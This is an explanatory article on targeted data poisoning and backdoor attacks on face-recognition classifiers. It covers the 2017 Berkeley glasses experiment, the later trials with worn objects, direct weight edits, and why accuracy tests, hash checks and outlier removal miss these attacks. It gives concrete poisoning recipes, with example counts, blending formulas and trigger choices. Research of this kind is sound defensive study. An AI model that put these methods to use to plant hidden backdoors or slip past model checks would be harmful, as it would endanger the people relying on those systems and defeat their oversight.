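# Data poisoning that makes a model misclassify chosen inputs

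## What the attack is and how it differs from other attacks

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training examples. A face-recognition model, for instance, learns to tell people apart from a large collection of photographs, each labelled with a name. Suppose someone secretly adds a few dozen photographs of various people, all wearing the same pair of reading glasses and all labelled with the name of an employee who may open any door in the building. A model trained on this collection can learn to identify anyone wearing those glasses as that employee. Anyone who wears them then gets in, while the model still recognises everybody else correctly, including people in other glasses. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory test of this attack, in which about 50 added photographs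 among some 600,000 made it work more than nine times in ten.

Each photograph that the attacker adds or alters is a poisoned example. The glasses are the trigger, the employee's name is the target label, and the link the model learns from the glasses to the name is a backdoor.

### Integrity and availability

Berkeley researchers working on spam filters and network intrusion detectors developed the terms used to classify such attacks. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks along three axes, which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) later refined. A causative attack influences the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the finished model already makes. An integrity attack gets something harmful through the system, while an availability attack stops the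 system from serving its legitimate users. A targeted attack concerns one particular input, while an indiscriminate attack can use any input from a broad class, and an attack can fall anywhere between the two.

Their example of a causative integrity attack is a spammer who wants to get the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" past a filter. He first sends the victim harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words occur cannot tell the two apart, so once it has retrained on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it lets the advertisement through. In the corresponding availability attack, the messages mix spam with ordinary words, so the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts to block normal mail.

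The meanings of "availability" and "integrity" have since changed. In 2006 an availability attack caused so many errors of both kinds that the system became unusable. By 2010 the Berkeley group associated availability mainly with false alarms and integrity with missed threats. That distinction works for a filter with two possible answers, but a face-recognition model may have a thousand, none of which means "harmless". *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), defines integrity more broadly. An attack violates integrity if it makes the model's predictions serve the attacker's objective, while availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs. An attack that makes a filter block one message from a business rival is a targeted availability attack in the Berkeley scheme, but it fits NIST's category of targeted poisoning, which is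 a type of integrity attack.

In NIST's terminology, integrity and availability poisoning both change training data, but integrity poisoning makes the model err only on inputs the attacker chose, while availability poisoning makes it worse overall.

### From one input to everyone in the same glasses

The narrowest form is a single-input attack, which aims to make the model misclassify one input, called the target input. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a lender's training data so that the model will approve his application. The application itself is ordinary, and it is the target input.

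A slightly broader attack targets one input and its near-copies. Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who wants the model to mistake his face for somebody else's. He uses one photograph of himself, but no camera reproduces a photograph exactly, so the attack must also cover small variations. They let each colour value in the image shift by up to 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. An even broader attack, which NIST calls subpopulation poisoning, targets every input in a natural group, such as all records that share a few features. Larger groups require more poisoned examples.

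A trigger, such as a pair of glasses, works on the most inputs, since any face wearing the glasses becomes an attacking input. But somebody has to put the trigger into the input when the model is in use. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the test input. In a single-input attack, the attacker doesn't need to change the test input, but must know well in advance which input to target.

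A nearest-neighbour classifier shows how a few examples can change one answer and leave the rest alone. It stores labelled examples and gives a new input the label of the stored example most like it. For example, a lender might have 56 past applicants, with credit scores of 300, 310, 320 and so on up to 850. The lender refused everyone below 600 and approved the rest. A new applicant scores 543. The nearest stored score is 540, which belongs to someone the lender refused, so the classifier refuses him.

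Now the attacker adds one record with a score of 544 and the label "approved". It is one point from the target, while the genuine record is three points away, so the model's answer changes to "approved". Few other answers change. The only whole-number scores now wrongly approved are 543 to 546, with ties at 542 and 547.

Letting the five nearest records vote makes the attack harder. For a score of 543, those are 520, 530, 540, 550 and 560, all refusals. One poisoned record at 544 replaces 520, but the vote is still four to one for refusal. A second at 542 replaces 560 and makes it three to two. A third at 545 replaces 530, and the vote becomes three to two for approval. In general, if an odd number *k* of neighbours vote and all of them would have voted correctly, the attacker needs (*k* + 1)/2 poisoned examples. The attack also affects a wider range of scores, since every score from 533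 to 555 is now approved.

Now suppose the lender has ten times as many genuine records, one point apart, and the attacker moves his own records in to match. Both damaged ranges become a tenth as wide. The attacker still needs one and three records respectively, but these are now a much smaller share of the data.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are unusually easy to attack this way because each stored example mainly affects the inputs closest to it. A linear classifier separates two classes with one straight boundary, so moving the boundary for one input moves it for others too. Even so, Gupta and colleagues found a handwritten 0 that a linear classifier could misclassify as a 4 after changes to just two of thousands of labels. All of a neural network's training examples jointly shape its parameters, so there is no comparably simple way to count the changes an attack needs. Researchers mostly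 have to poison the data, train the network and check whether the attack worked.

### Adversarial glasses

The poisoning experiment is easy to confuse with an attack from a year earlier, in which a different pair of glasses fooled face recognition. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) explicitly ruled out poisoning. Their attacker acts after training has finished and changes only her own appearance, which makes the attack exploratory in the Berkeley terms.

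In the main experiments, the attacker uses her knowledge of the model's internals to design the frames. She starts with plain coloured frames drawn onto photographs of her own face. She then calculates how a small change in each pixel's colour would raise the probability the model assigns to the person she wants to impersonate. She adjusts the colours, recalculates, and repeats this up to 300 times, with extra terms that favour smooth patterns and colours a printer can reproduce. Then she prints the frames for about 22 cents and fixes them to a real pair of glasses.

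Three of the researchers wore such frames in front of a camera, each trying to pass as two randomly assigned people. In four of the six pairings the model accepted about 88% or more of the photographs, and in the other two about one in six. The conditions favoured the attack, since the room had no outside windows and the subjects stayed at a fixed distance from the camera. Requiring a minimum confidence for a match reduced the share of one man's photographs that passed as the actress Milla Jovovich from 88% to 48%.

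Chen and colleagues pointed out that Sharif's 2016 frames had to be made for each person, whereas a poisoned model responds to shop-bought glasses on anyone who knows which pair to wear. Some later attacks like Sharif's also work across wearers. In *Adversarial Generative Nets*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) used a network to generate the frames, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the resulting glasses as independent of the attacker's face. *Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi and colleagues, 2021) presents a face-mask pattern that works across wearers.

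Data poisoning differs from adversarial glasses mainly in that it creates the weakness it exploits. Adversarial glasses exploit a weakness already present in a model that hasn't been tampered with, so the attacker has to find a pattern that triggers it. With poisoning, the attacker can first choose almost any object, and the model then learns from the poisoned data to respond to it.

### Changing the weights directly

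An attacker with access to the finished model can edit its weights directly, without touching the training data. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a network's behaviour depends on them. NIST classes this attack as model poisoning. Recent work on face recognition shows that it can produce much the same effects as data poisoning.

That work concerns a different kind of system from the one in the opening example. Closed-set recognition chooses among the people seen in training, so each has a label that an attacker can target. Open-set recognition compares faces of people who were not in the training data. A network called the feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, the embedding, and two faces match if their lists are close. Adding a person requires only enrolment, which means storing their face to match against later images.

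Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, attacked an open-set facial recognition system by applying a simple linear transformation to the last layer of its feature extractor. The attack required no training, only some photographs of the people targeted. One such edit made the system classify photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47% of the time. Another made it fail to match two photographs of the same celebrity in 97% to 98% of cases, depending on the celebrity. Accuracy on other people mostly fell by less than 0.05%. Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, found that the method works less well on several leading pretrained systems, but they also proposed a way around the problem.

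This attack uses no trigger. Zehavi and colleagues count that as an advantage, since a border officer can defeat a trigger such as glasses by asking the traveller to take them off. But the attacker has to get hold of the model or persuade people to download his version of it, whereas a poisoner needs only a way into the data.

A user can detect some edits to a model's weights by comparing the model file's cryptographic hash, a short string computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. A mismatch shows that somebody has altered the file. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) point out in *WIP* that this check can't detect data poisoning, because the developer's own training run produced the backdoor and the published hash matches the poisoned model. The check can also fail against edited weights, for example when the attacker presents his version as a legitimate retraining of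 the last layer. Retraining may well remove an edit to the weights, but a developer who retrains on the same poisoned data gives the model another chance to learn the backdoor.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Published attacks make different assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do, and a success rate means little without that information. The attacker may be able to read the whole training set, or only to add to it. He may know the model's architecture (the layout of the network) or nothing about it. Researchers call the attack white-box when he knows everything, including the training data, and black-box when he knows little or nothing. White-box attacks are less realistic, but they test a system against the worst case. Chen and colleagues instead assumed an attacker who knows neither the architecture nor any of the genuine training data and can only add a small number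 of examples, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might.

Control over labels mainly affects how visible the attack is. The photographs in the glasses example are dirty-label poison, because each shows one person under another's name, and a checker who knows the faces would notice. NIST observes that a single-input attack is easy if the attacker can set labels, because he can insert several examples with the target label, much as in the lender's records. Research on single-input attacks has therefore concentrated on clean-label poison, whose labels look right to a human checker.

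Some data supplies also let contributors provide examples but not choose the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware samples, but antivirus software decides its label. The spammer's messages about watches are also clean-label, because they are harmless when sent. NIST reports that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples.

### Measuring the attack, and why an accuracy test misses it

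Attack success rate means different things for trigger attacks and single-input attacks. For a trigger attack, it is the share of inputs containing the trigger that receive the target label. For single-input attacks, it is the share of attempts that succeed, each with its own target input. A rate of 90% can therefore mean that one poisoned model gives the target label to nine in ten photographs of people wearing the trigger glasses, or that nine in ten attempts on different inputs succeeded.

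Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs that are not under attack. The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. Even when this rate is low, the poisoned examples can make up a large share of one class. If an attacker adds 25 poisoned photographs under one person's name to a training set of 100,000 photographs, 100 for each of 1,000 people, they make up about 0.025% of the whole set but 20% of the photographs under that name.

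Developers usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on examples they kept out of training. NIST notes that availability poisoning tends to show up in this check because it lowers the standard measures. Integrity poisoning may not. If one target input happens to be among 10,000 test examples, misclassifying it lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. If the attack uses a trigger, such as the glasses, the test set most likely contains no example of it, so the model can misclassify everyone who wears them with no drop in test accuracy.

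Testing the model on people who wear glasses would not necessarily reveal the backdoor either. Chen and colleagues also measured how often the wrong accessory triggers the backdoor, and by their standard, a good attack has a rate of 0%. To detect such an attack, a tester would need to try the right pair of glasses, and only the attacker knows which pair that is.

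## The 2017 face-recognition experiment with glasses

The glasses example comes from an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. Chen and colleagues imagined a company that had replaced its badge reader with a face-recognition camera at the door, as the Chinese technology firm Baidu had already done. Companies that build such systems usually have an in-house team label the photographs. In this scenario, the attacker is a dishonest member of that team or an intruder with the same access.

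The attacker has little beyond that access. He doesn't know the model or its genuine data, and he takes no part in the training. Earlier poisoning research often let the attacker supply about a fifth of the training set. A few months before, a New York University team had used a Post-it note to make a model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but that attack relied on full access to the model during training, according to VICE's *How to Turn a Pair of Glasses Into an AI-Fooling Spy Tool*.

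The insider does have one important power, choosing the labels. All the poisoned examples in the experiment are dirty-label, and the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that such examples require access to the labelling process.

### The data and the models

The images came from the YouTube Aligned Face dataset, a collection of faces cropped from video frames. Chen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They split these into a training set, a test set with ten images of each person, and a separate pool from which the attacker made the poisoned examples. The pool was separate to represent an attacker who doesn't know the training data. The setup still favors the attacker, because the pool came from the same collection as the training images and so had the same cropping and picture quality. An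 insider would probably have similar images, but an outsider might not.

Most of the tests used DeepID, a nine-layer network that the Berkeley group trained from scratch. When trained without poison, it identified 97.83% of the test images correctly. Some tests used VGG-Face, a 38-layer network already trained by its developers on 2.6 million images of celebrities. For these tests, the group kept the first 37 layers unchanged and trained a new last layer on their own data.

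Both models did closed-set recognition. The attack depends on this because the poisoned examples must be labeled with a name. The experiment didn't test open-set systems.

A model's most likely label can still have a low probability, so the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target label a probability above 0.85, a threshold they took from Sharif and colleagues. They treated anything lower as "not sure". When they tested whether the wrong glasses could also trigger the backdoor, they removed the threshold, so that even a low-confidence prediction of the target label would count against the attack.

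### One photograph

The narrowest version of the attack covers one photograph and its near-copies. In one run the photograph showed a man named Kevin Satterfield, and the target label was "Louisa Baileche". If *x* is the photograph, written as a long list of colour values, the attack covers every image of the form

clip(*x* + *δ*), where each entry of *δ* lies between −5 and 5.

The clip operation sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255. The attacker draws five such noisy copies at random, labels them all "Louisa Baileche" and adds them to the training set.

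After training, the researchers tested the model on the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. They repeated the experiment ten times with different photographs and target labels. The attack succeeded on every image in every run, with probabilities close to 1. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

This is a strong result about a small set of images. The random noise imitates slight differences between cameras, but not the differences in expression, angle and lighting when a person walks up to a door.

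### Patterns and pasted glasses

To let many different people through, the attacker needs a trigger. Chen and colleagues first tried blending a picture over the entire photograph. If *k* is the trigger picture and *x* the photograph, the result is

*α* × *k* + (1 − *α*) × *x*,

where *α* sets how strongly the trigger shows. With *α* at 0.2, a pixel with a value of 50 in the trigger and 200 in the photograph becomes 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170. The attacker can use a low *α* in the training images, where someone might look, and a higher one when he attacks.

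One trigger was a drawing of the cartoon cat Hello Kitty. The researchers blended it into 115 training images at 2% strength, too faint to see. The trained model gave the target label to 83.00% of faces with the cat at 20% strength, and to 37.26% at 10% strength. The other trigger was a square of random coloured noise, which is harder to spot than the cat at the same strength. When the researchers blended the noise into 115 training images at 20% strength, the model gave the target label to 97.43% of faces with the noise at 50% strength.

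The Hello Kitty pattern also caused the largest drop in clean accuracy, to 95.59%, with 1,154 poisoned examples at 2% strength. At that strength the poisoned images are practically ordinary faces labeled with the wrong name, which probably explains why the model began to misidentify clean images.

An attacker standing at a door can't blend a cartoon over his whole face, so the researchers next used glasses as the trigger. They took one picture of purple sunglasses and one of black-framed reading glasses from the internet and pasted each onto photographs of faces in three sizes. The opaque pixels of the glasses picture replaced those beneath them, leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. With 57 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time for medium-sized glasses of either kind.

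The last method combines pasting with blending. In the training images, the glasses are faint, with *α* at 0.2, and the rest of the face is unchanged. In the attack, they appear at full strength, as if someone were wearing them. With 57 examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time using the medium purple sunglasses, but only 7.25% of the time using the large black frames. With 115 examples, the success rate for the medium black frames was still only 22.13%. Every pair exceeded 90% only with 577 examples. Chen and colleagues suggested that sunglasses work better because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

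Clean accuracy in the tests with glasses stayed between 97.50% and 98.00%, so it did not reveal the attack. But the test set holds 12,830 images, ten for each person, so clean accuracy would drop by less than 0.08 percentage points even if the poisoned model failed on all ten pictures of the employee whose name the attacker had used. Chen and colleagues report no separate figure for that person.

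Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) obtained a similar result in *Fine-Pruning*. They also trained DeepID on 1,283 people from the YouTube collection, with 100 images each. They pasted sunglasses onto the faces of 180 randomly selected people and changed the labels to the target's. Their model classified 97.8% of clean test images correctly and gave the target label to every test image with the sunglasses.

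### Real glasses on real faces

In the tests described so far, a program added the glasses digitally, copying their pixels to the right place on a stored image. Chen and colleagues also tested two real pairs, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses. Five friends wore each pair and were photographed from five angles, giving 50 photographs in all.

Adding images with pasted-on glasses to the training data was not enough to make the model misclassify photographs of people actually wearing the glasses. The attacker also had to add real photographs of people wearing them. For each pair of glasses, the researchers used 20 photographs of four people as poisoned examples and kept five photographs of a fifth person for the test. They also added between 0 and 180 edited images with a picture of the same glasses faintly pasted on. The model had therefore seen the glasses on real faces during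 training, but had never seen the face of the person in the test.

Success varied widely from person to person. With the sunglasses, two of the five people got the target label on all their photographs once the training data held 40 poisoned examples, 20 real and 20 edited. For the other three, some photographs still did not get the target label with 200 poisoned examples. The reading glasses worked less well, and with 80 poisoned examples the researchers could say only that everyone got the target label at least 20% of the time.

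With five photographs per person, each photograph accounts for 20% of that person's score. Even a perfect score is weak evidence, because an attack that works 55% of the time would succeed on five independent photographs about once in 20 tries. Five pictures of one friend in the same glasses are hardly independent, so the evidence is even weaker.

The researchers drew a more worrying conclusion from the same figures. At least one angle worked for every person, so an intruder could turn his head until he found one that did. Some of the successful photographs showed little more than the side of the glasses frame. How much trying different angles would help an intruder depends on how many attempts the door allows, which the trial did not cover.

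Edited images worked better with the glasses at full strength than with faint ones, and 20 to 40 poisoned examples were enough for some people. But for one volunteer in the reading glasses, the attack succeeded only 40% of the time with 200 examples.

The well-known figure of about 50 examples for more than 90% success applies to the glasses pasted onto photos. It is easily confused with the results for real glasses. VICE opened its report with an intruder in Ray-Ban eyeglasses and then wrote that the trick had worked every time for two of the five volunteers, but that result was for sunglasses. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, who later ran a larger trial with worn objects, called the 2017 results "mixed" in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020).

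The trial also included the one-photograph attack, which again had a 100% success rate with five noisy copies of any of the 50 photographs. But this attack allows only for variation from added noise, so the result doesn't show that a second photograph of the same person would also be misclassified.

### Why so few examples are enough

Fifty-seven poisoned images can be enough for the attack to work, even among hundreds of thousands of images. A small example with logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, shows why.

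Suppose the model only has to decide whether a photograph shows the employee, and it sees two features. The feature *f* is 1 if the face resembles the employee's and 0 if it doesn't. The feature *g* is 1 if the person is wearing the attacker's glasses and 0 otherwise. The model computes a score,

*s* = *b* + *a* × *f* + *v* × *g*,

and turns it into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*). Training adjusts the three numbers *b*, *a* and *v*. Each example pushes each of them by an amount equal to (*y* − *p*) times the matching feature, where *y* is 1 if the label is the employee's name and 0 if it isn't. For *b*, which applies to every photograph, the feature is always 1. Training settles when the pushes on each number cancel out.

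An example without the glasses has *g* = 0, so training on it does not directly change *v*. No matter how many such photographs there are, they do not directly influence how the glasses affect the model's output.

In this example, the clean data contains 10,000 photographs that don't resemble the employee and 100 that do, none of them with the glasses. In each group, 1% of the labels contradict appearances because of odd angles and lookalikes, which keeps the learned values finite. Training settles at *b* = −4.6 and *a* = 9.2, so the model gives a stranger a 1% probability of being the employee and gives the employee 99%. Because no photograph includes the glasses, *v* stays at its initial value of zero.

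Now the attacker adds five photographs of strangers in the glasses, labelled with the employee's name. The model initially gives each a probability of 1%, so each pushes *v* up by 0.99, and no clean example pushes it down. Once *v* passes about 6.3, any stranger in the glasses gets a probability above 85%. The five examples also push *b* up, but the 10,000 clean photographs counteract this. As *v* grows, the errors on the poisoned examples shrink, and so does their effect on *b*. A stranger without the glasses still ends up with a probability of 1%.

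Clean photographs that contain the glasses change the picture. Suppose four other people in the data own the same pair and appear under their own names. Each of them pushes *v* down by *p*. With *n* poisoned examples, the pushes balance when *n* × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*, which gives

*p* = *n*/(*n* + 4).

The attacker now needs 23 examples to get above 0.85. The number of photographs without glasses, here 10,000, isn't in the formula, so increasing it would make no difference. The attacker has to outweigh the clean examples that contain his trigger, and there may be almost none for an unusual pair of glasses.

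Theory supports this for simple models. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) showed that when a trigger uses features absent from the clean data, the attack succeeds with a large enough number of poisoned examples, even if they are a vanishing share of the training data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proved that for linear models a single, sufficiently strong example can be enough.

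The weights of trained models show the same effect. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 7s from 1s after stamping a small patch on the bottom right corner of some training images and changing their labels. The poisoned classifier's weights for that corner grew large. Classifiers learned larger patches faster, which is consistent with the better results with sunglasses in the Berkeley experiment. Penalising large weights, a common way to keep a model simple, made classifiers learn the backdoor more slowly.

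The simple model also explains why poisoning with faint glasses works. If a faint pair counts as *g* = 0.2, *v* has to reach 46 before a stranger in the training images gets a probability of 99%. At full strength, with *g* = 1, the same *v* gives a score above 41 and a probability of almost 100%. Learning is slower, though, because each faint example raises *v* only a fifth as much and *v* has to rise five times as far. That may be why the thin black frames, which were already faint, needed so many more examples. The opposite happens with real glasses seen from the side. If the model learned *v* = 9.2 from clear pictures and a side view registers as *g* = 0.5, the score is 0 and the probability is 50%, which is too low to open the door.

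DeepID has to build a feature for glasses from pixels while it learns 1,283 faces. No formula gives the number of training examples this takes, so the example explains why the number can be small but not why it was 57.

### Why the wrong glasses failed

Chen and colleagues also put other sunglasses and reading glasses on the test faces, and the success rate was always 0%. In the logistic regression, this result depends on the clean data. The model could have one more feature, which is 1 for glasses of any kind. Every poisoned example would then have both this feature and the one for the attacker's pair. If nobody in the clean data wears glasses, the two weights receive identical updates, so when their sum reaches 10.6, each is 5.3. A stranger in a different pair then has a score of −4.6 + 5.3 = 0.7 and a probability of 67%, so the wrong glasses also trigger the backdoor. If the clean data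 include people in ordinary glasses under their own names, training on those examples keeps the weight for glasses in general low, and the backdoor has to rely on the weight for the attacker's pair.

When Wenger and colleagues put a sunglasses backdoor in a face-recognition network, only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever triggered it. After they removed the three people who wore eyeglasses from the clean training data and retrained the network, all 15 pairs triggered the backdoor every time. The Berkeley backdoor may have been so selective for the same reason, since a collection of more than a thousand people from YouTube almost certainly includes some who wear glasses.

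Testing a few wrong pairs of glasses also reveals little about what a determined outsider could find. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) constructed new working triggers for poisoned image classifiers without knowing the original trigger. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) searched a compromised face-recognition network for everyday triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Their method's top five guesses included the correct trigger 74% of the time.

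### Fifty-seven out of how many?

The 57 poisoned examples equal 0.0095% of the roughly 600,000 images in the collection. But DeepID wasn't trained on all those images equally often. Some people had many more pictures than others, so in each epoch, or round of training, the researchers drew 90 images at random for each of the 1,283 names. That makes 115,470 images per epoch, and 57 is 0.049% of that, about five times the first percentage.

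The researchers seem to have based the numbers of poisoned examples on the smaller total, 115,470. They tested 57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154 poisoned examples, which are 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of that total, rounded down.

Even so, 0.049% is the maximum. The poisoned examples carry the target's name, so the 90 places are filled from a pool that also includes the target's genuine pictures, and Chen and colleagues don't say that the poisoned ones were always drawn. The average person in the collection has about 468 images. If the target has that many and every image is equally likely to be drawn, about ten of the 57 poisoned examples appear in a typical epoch, or 0.0085% of the images in it. If the target has just 90 genuine training images, about 35 appear, or 0.03%.

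Repetition partly makes up for this. Training ran for 450 epochs, so for an average target the model would have trained on each poisoned image about 77 times.

Poisoned images make up a far larger share of the pictures under the target's own name, however they are counted. For the average target, 57 poisoned images are about 11% of the pictures with that name, and for a target with 90 genuine ones they are 39%. The total is more certain in the replication by Liu and colleagues, because they used 90 training images for each of the 1,283 people. If they altered one picture for each of their 180 people, about 0.16% of the training set was poisoned.

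### The defences the researchers tried

One obvious check is to look for names with too many images. Chen and colleagues dismissed it because the number of images per name already varied widely before any poisoning, so an extra 57 would not stand out.

The researchers also tried to remove outliers. They averaged all the training images, measured each image's pixel-by-pixel distance from that average, and discarded the most distant 5%. This would discard tens of thousands of images if applied to the whole collection, and it caught none of the poisoned examples from either the one-photograph attack or the attack with faint glasses.

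The Berkeley outlier test was unlikely to succeed because it compares pixels and ignores labels, and a face with faint glasses is an ordinary picture whose only serious flaw is its label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried a check that does use labels, on a different set of images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted examples and used it to find the images with the least plausible labels. Of 50,000 training images, 100 were poisoned. The 300 most suspicious images included about 20 of these, whereas a random 300 would be expected to include fewer than one. The poisoned images they found were clearly mislabelled to the human eye. The Berkeley test's failure is therefore weak evidence that dirty-label poison is hard to detect.

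The last defence was to start from VGG-Face, a model trained on clean data. The attacker could influence only its last layer, so the attack had to rely on features that the first 37 layers already detected. The table gives the number of poisoned examples and the attack success rate for each model.

| Trigger or target | DeepID | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 5 examples: 100% | 5 examples: 100% |
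| Hello Kitty, 5% strength in training, 20% in the attack | 230 examples: 95.70% | 1,154 examples: 92.70% |
| Random noise, 20% in training, 50% in the attack | 115 examples: 97.43% | 11 examples: 99.86% |
| Medium purple sunglasses, full strength throughout | 57 examples: about 90% | 230 examples: 93.13% |
| Medium purple sunglasses, faint in training | 57 examples: over 90% | 1,154 examples: 95.12% |

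The clean layers made the faint sunglasses much harder to plant. With 1,154 poisoned examples, about seven in ten pictures under an average target's name would show somebody else. But the same layers made random noise about ten times easier to plant, possibly because noise produces an embedding unlike that of any normal face. The last layer of VGG-Face is a logistic regression with many labels, so poisoned examples would easily link a feature to the target's label if no clean example used that feature.

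The pretrained layers gave no clear protection against the real glasses. The model assigned the target label to every photograph of one volunteer in the reading glasses after the attacker added only the 20 real pictures of the other four people. With DeepID, 200 poisoned examples had not been enough for the same volunteer.

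## Later experiments with worn objects and complete face-recognition systems

The 2017 trial with real glasses used two pairs and a few friends. Wenger and colleagues ran a larger trial with seven everyday objects: sunglasses, a bandana, coloured dot stickers, two temporary face tattoos, white tape and clip-on earrings. They photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors and collected 3,205 photographs, 535 of them without any of the objects.

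That is too few to train a face-recognition network from scratch, so the researchers started from three networks already trained on a large collection of faces: VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50. They gave each a new last layer for the ten volunteers' names and retrained only the last two layers. The poisoned examples were photographs of volunteers wearing one of the objects, all labelled with the target volunteer's name. Each volunteer was the target in turn. The table gives the average attack success rate when poisoned examples made up a quarter of the training photographs.

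| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Even the earrings had a clear effect, since an unpoisoned model with ten possible labels gave the target's name to about 10% of the photographs.

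The sunglasses left clean accuracy at 99% or higher on all three networks. The dot stickers lowered it from 99% or more without poison to 90% on DenseNet and ResNet50, and the earrings lowered it to 63% on DenseNet. An ordinary accuracy test would probably have caught some of these attacks.

Poor image quality did little to stop the attack. The researchers blurred and compressed the test photographs and added noise, as a bad camera or a slow connection might. The sunglasses and the bandana still worked as triggers, even when the photographs were so degraded that the model misidentified people wearing neither.

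These success rates are much higher than those of the 2017 trial, but the test was easier in one respect. The Berkeley group always tested on people who did not appear in the poisoned examples. Wenger and colleagues picked the poisoned photographs at random and tested on the remaining ones, so the model had almost certainly trained on photographs of the same person wearing the same object, labelled with the target's name. Their trial is good evidence that worn objects can trigger a backdoor, but weaker evidence that they would work for someone who is not in the poisoned examples.

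In the earlier trial in 2017, pasting pictures of glasses onto training images was not enough to make a model respond to real glasses. But when Wenger and colleagues pasted sunglasses or a bandana onto clean photographs and trained models with up to 40% of the training set poisoned, the real objects triggered the backdoor about as well as pasted ones. The higher share of poisoned images or the familiar faces in the test may explain the difference. If the newer result holds more widely, an attacker doesn't need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger.

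### Why the earrings failed

The earrings' size can't explain their poor results, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. Wenger and colleagues suspected that the earrings' position was the cause. They first made class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In a model with the earring backdoor, the highlighted parts lay mainly on the face, whether or not the picture included earrings.

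They then moved the earring around with image-editing software and trained three models for each position. The attack's success rate fell as the earring moved away from the centre of the face, and the same happened with other objects. On VGG16, the rate was 99% with the earrings on the face and 69% with them off it. It fell from 98% to 72% for the bandana and from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses.

The training method probably contributed to this. The earlier layers had already learned to tell people apart by their faces, and retraining did not change them, so the backdoor had to use whatever features those layers produced. Objects worn away from the face should be even less effective in a complete system, which crops the picture to the face before comparing it.

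An attacker can still choose from many triggers. Researchers have trained backdoors activated by a style of makeup, which they added to the photographs with software. Makeup would be harder than glasses to remove at a checkpoint.

### Comparing a quarter of the data with 57 images

Wenger and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs to control 15% to 25% of the training data. This is a far larger share than in the 2017 experiment, which used 57 images among some 600,000, mostly because the datasets differed in size.

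The Chicago group used 80% of its 535 clean photographs, or 428, for training. An attacker has to add 143 poisoned photographs to make up about 25% of the combined training set, or 76 to make up about 15%. The Berkeley trial with real glasses used a similar number, between 20 and 200. The percentages differ much more, because 57 images make up only 0.0095% of the Berkeley collection, and 25% is more than 2,000 times that share.

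In a collection of 600,000 photographs, 143 poisoned ones might not be enough. The logistic regression example suggests that clean photographs without the trigger do little to counteract a backdoor, so the number of poisoned examples would matter more than the rate. But the experiments differed in the networks, the number of names and the share of poison under the target's name. In the Chicago experiment, a target had about 43 clean training photographs, so 143 poisoned ones made up 77% of the pictures with that name. In the Berkeley experiment, the share was about 11% for an average target.

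In a test with a slightly more realistic dataset, the researchers added their ten volunteers to PubFig, a collection of photographs of 65 public figures. The attacker, like a dishonest crowdworker, could contribute only the volunteers' photographs, a quarter of which were poisoned. The target was one of the public figures, whose photographs the attacker could not alter. On VGG16, the attack succeeded every time with the sunglasses, at least 97% of the time with the bandana and both tattoos, 85% with the dots, and 68% with the white tape.

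### How current systems differ from the 2017 classifiers

The Berkeley and Chicago experiments attacked closed-set classifiers. A company that sells face-recognition systems for doors can't rely on such a classifier, because it doesn't know who its customers' employees will be. It needs open-set recognition, which its product usually performs by running several models in sequence.

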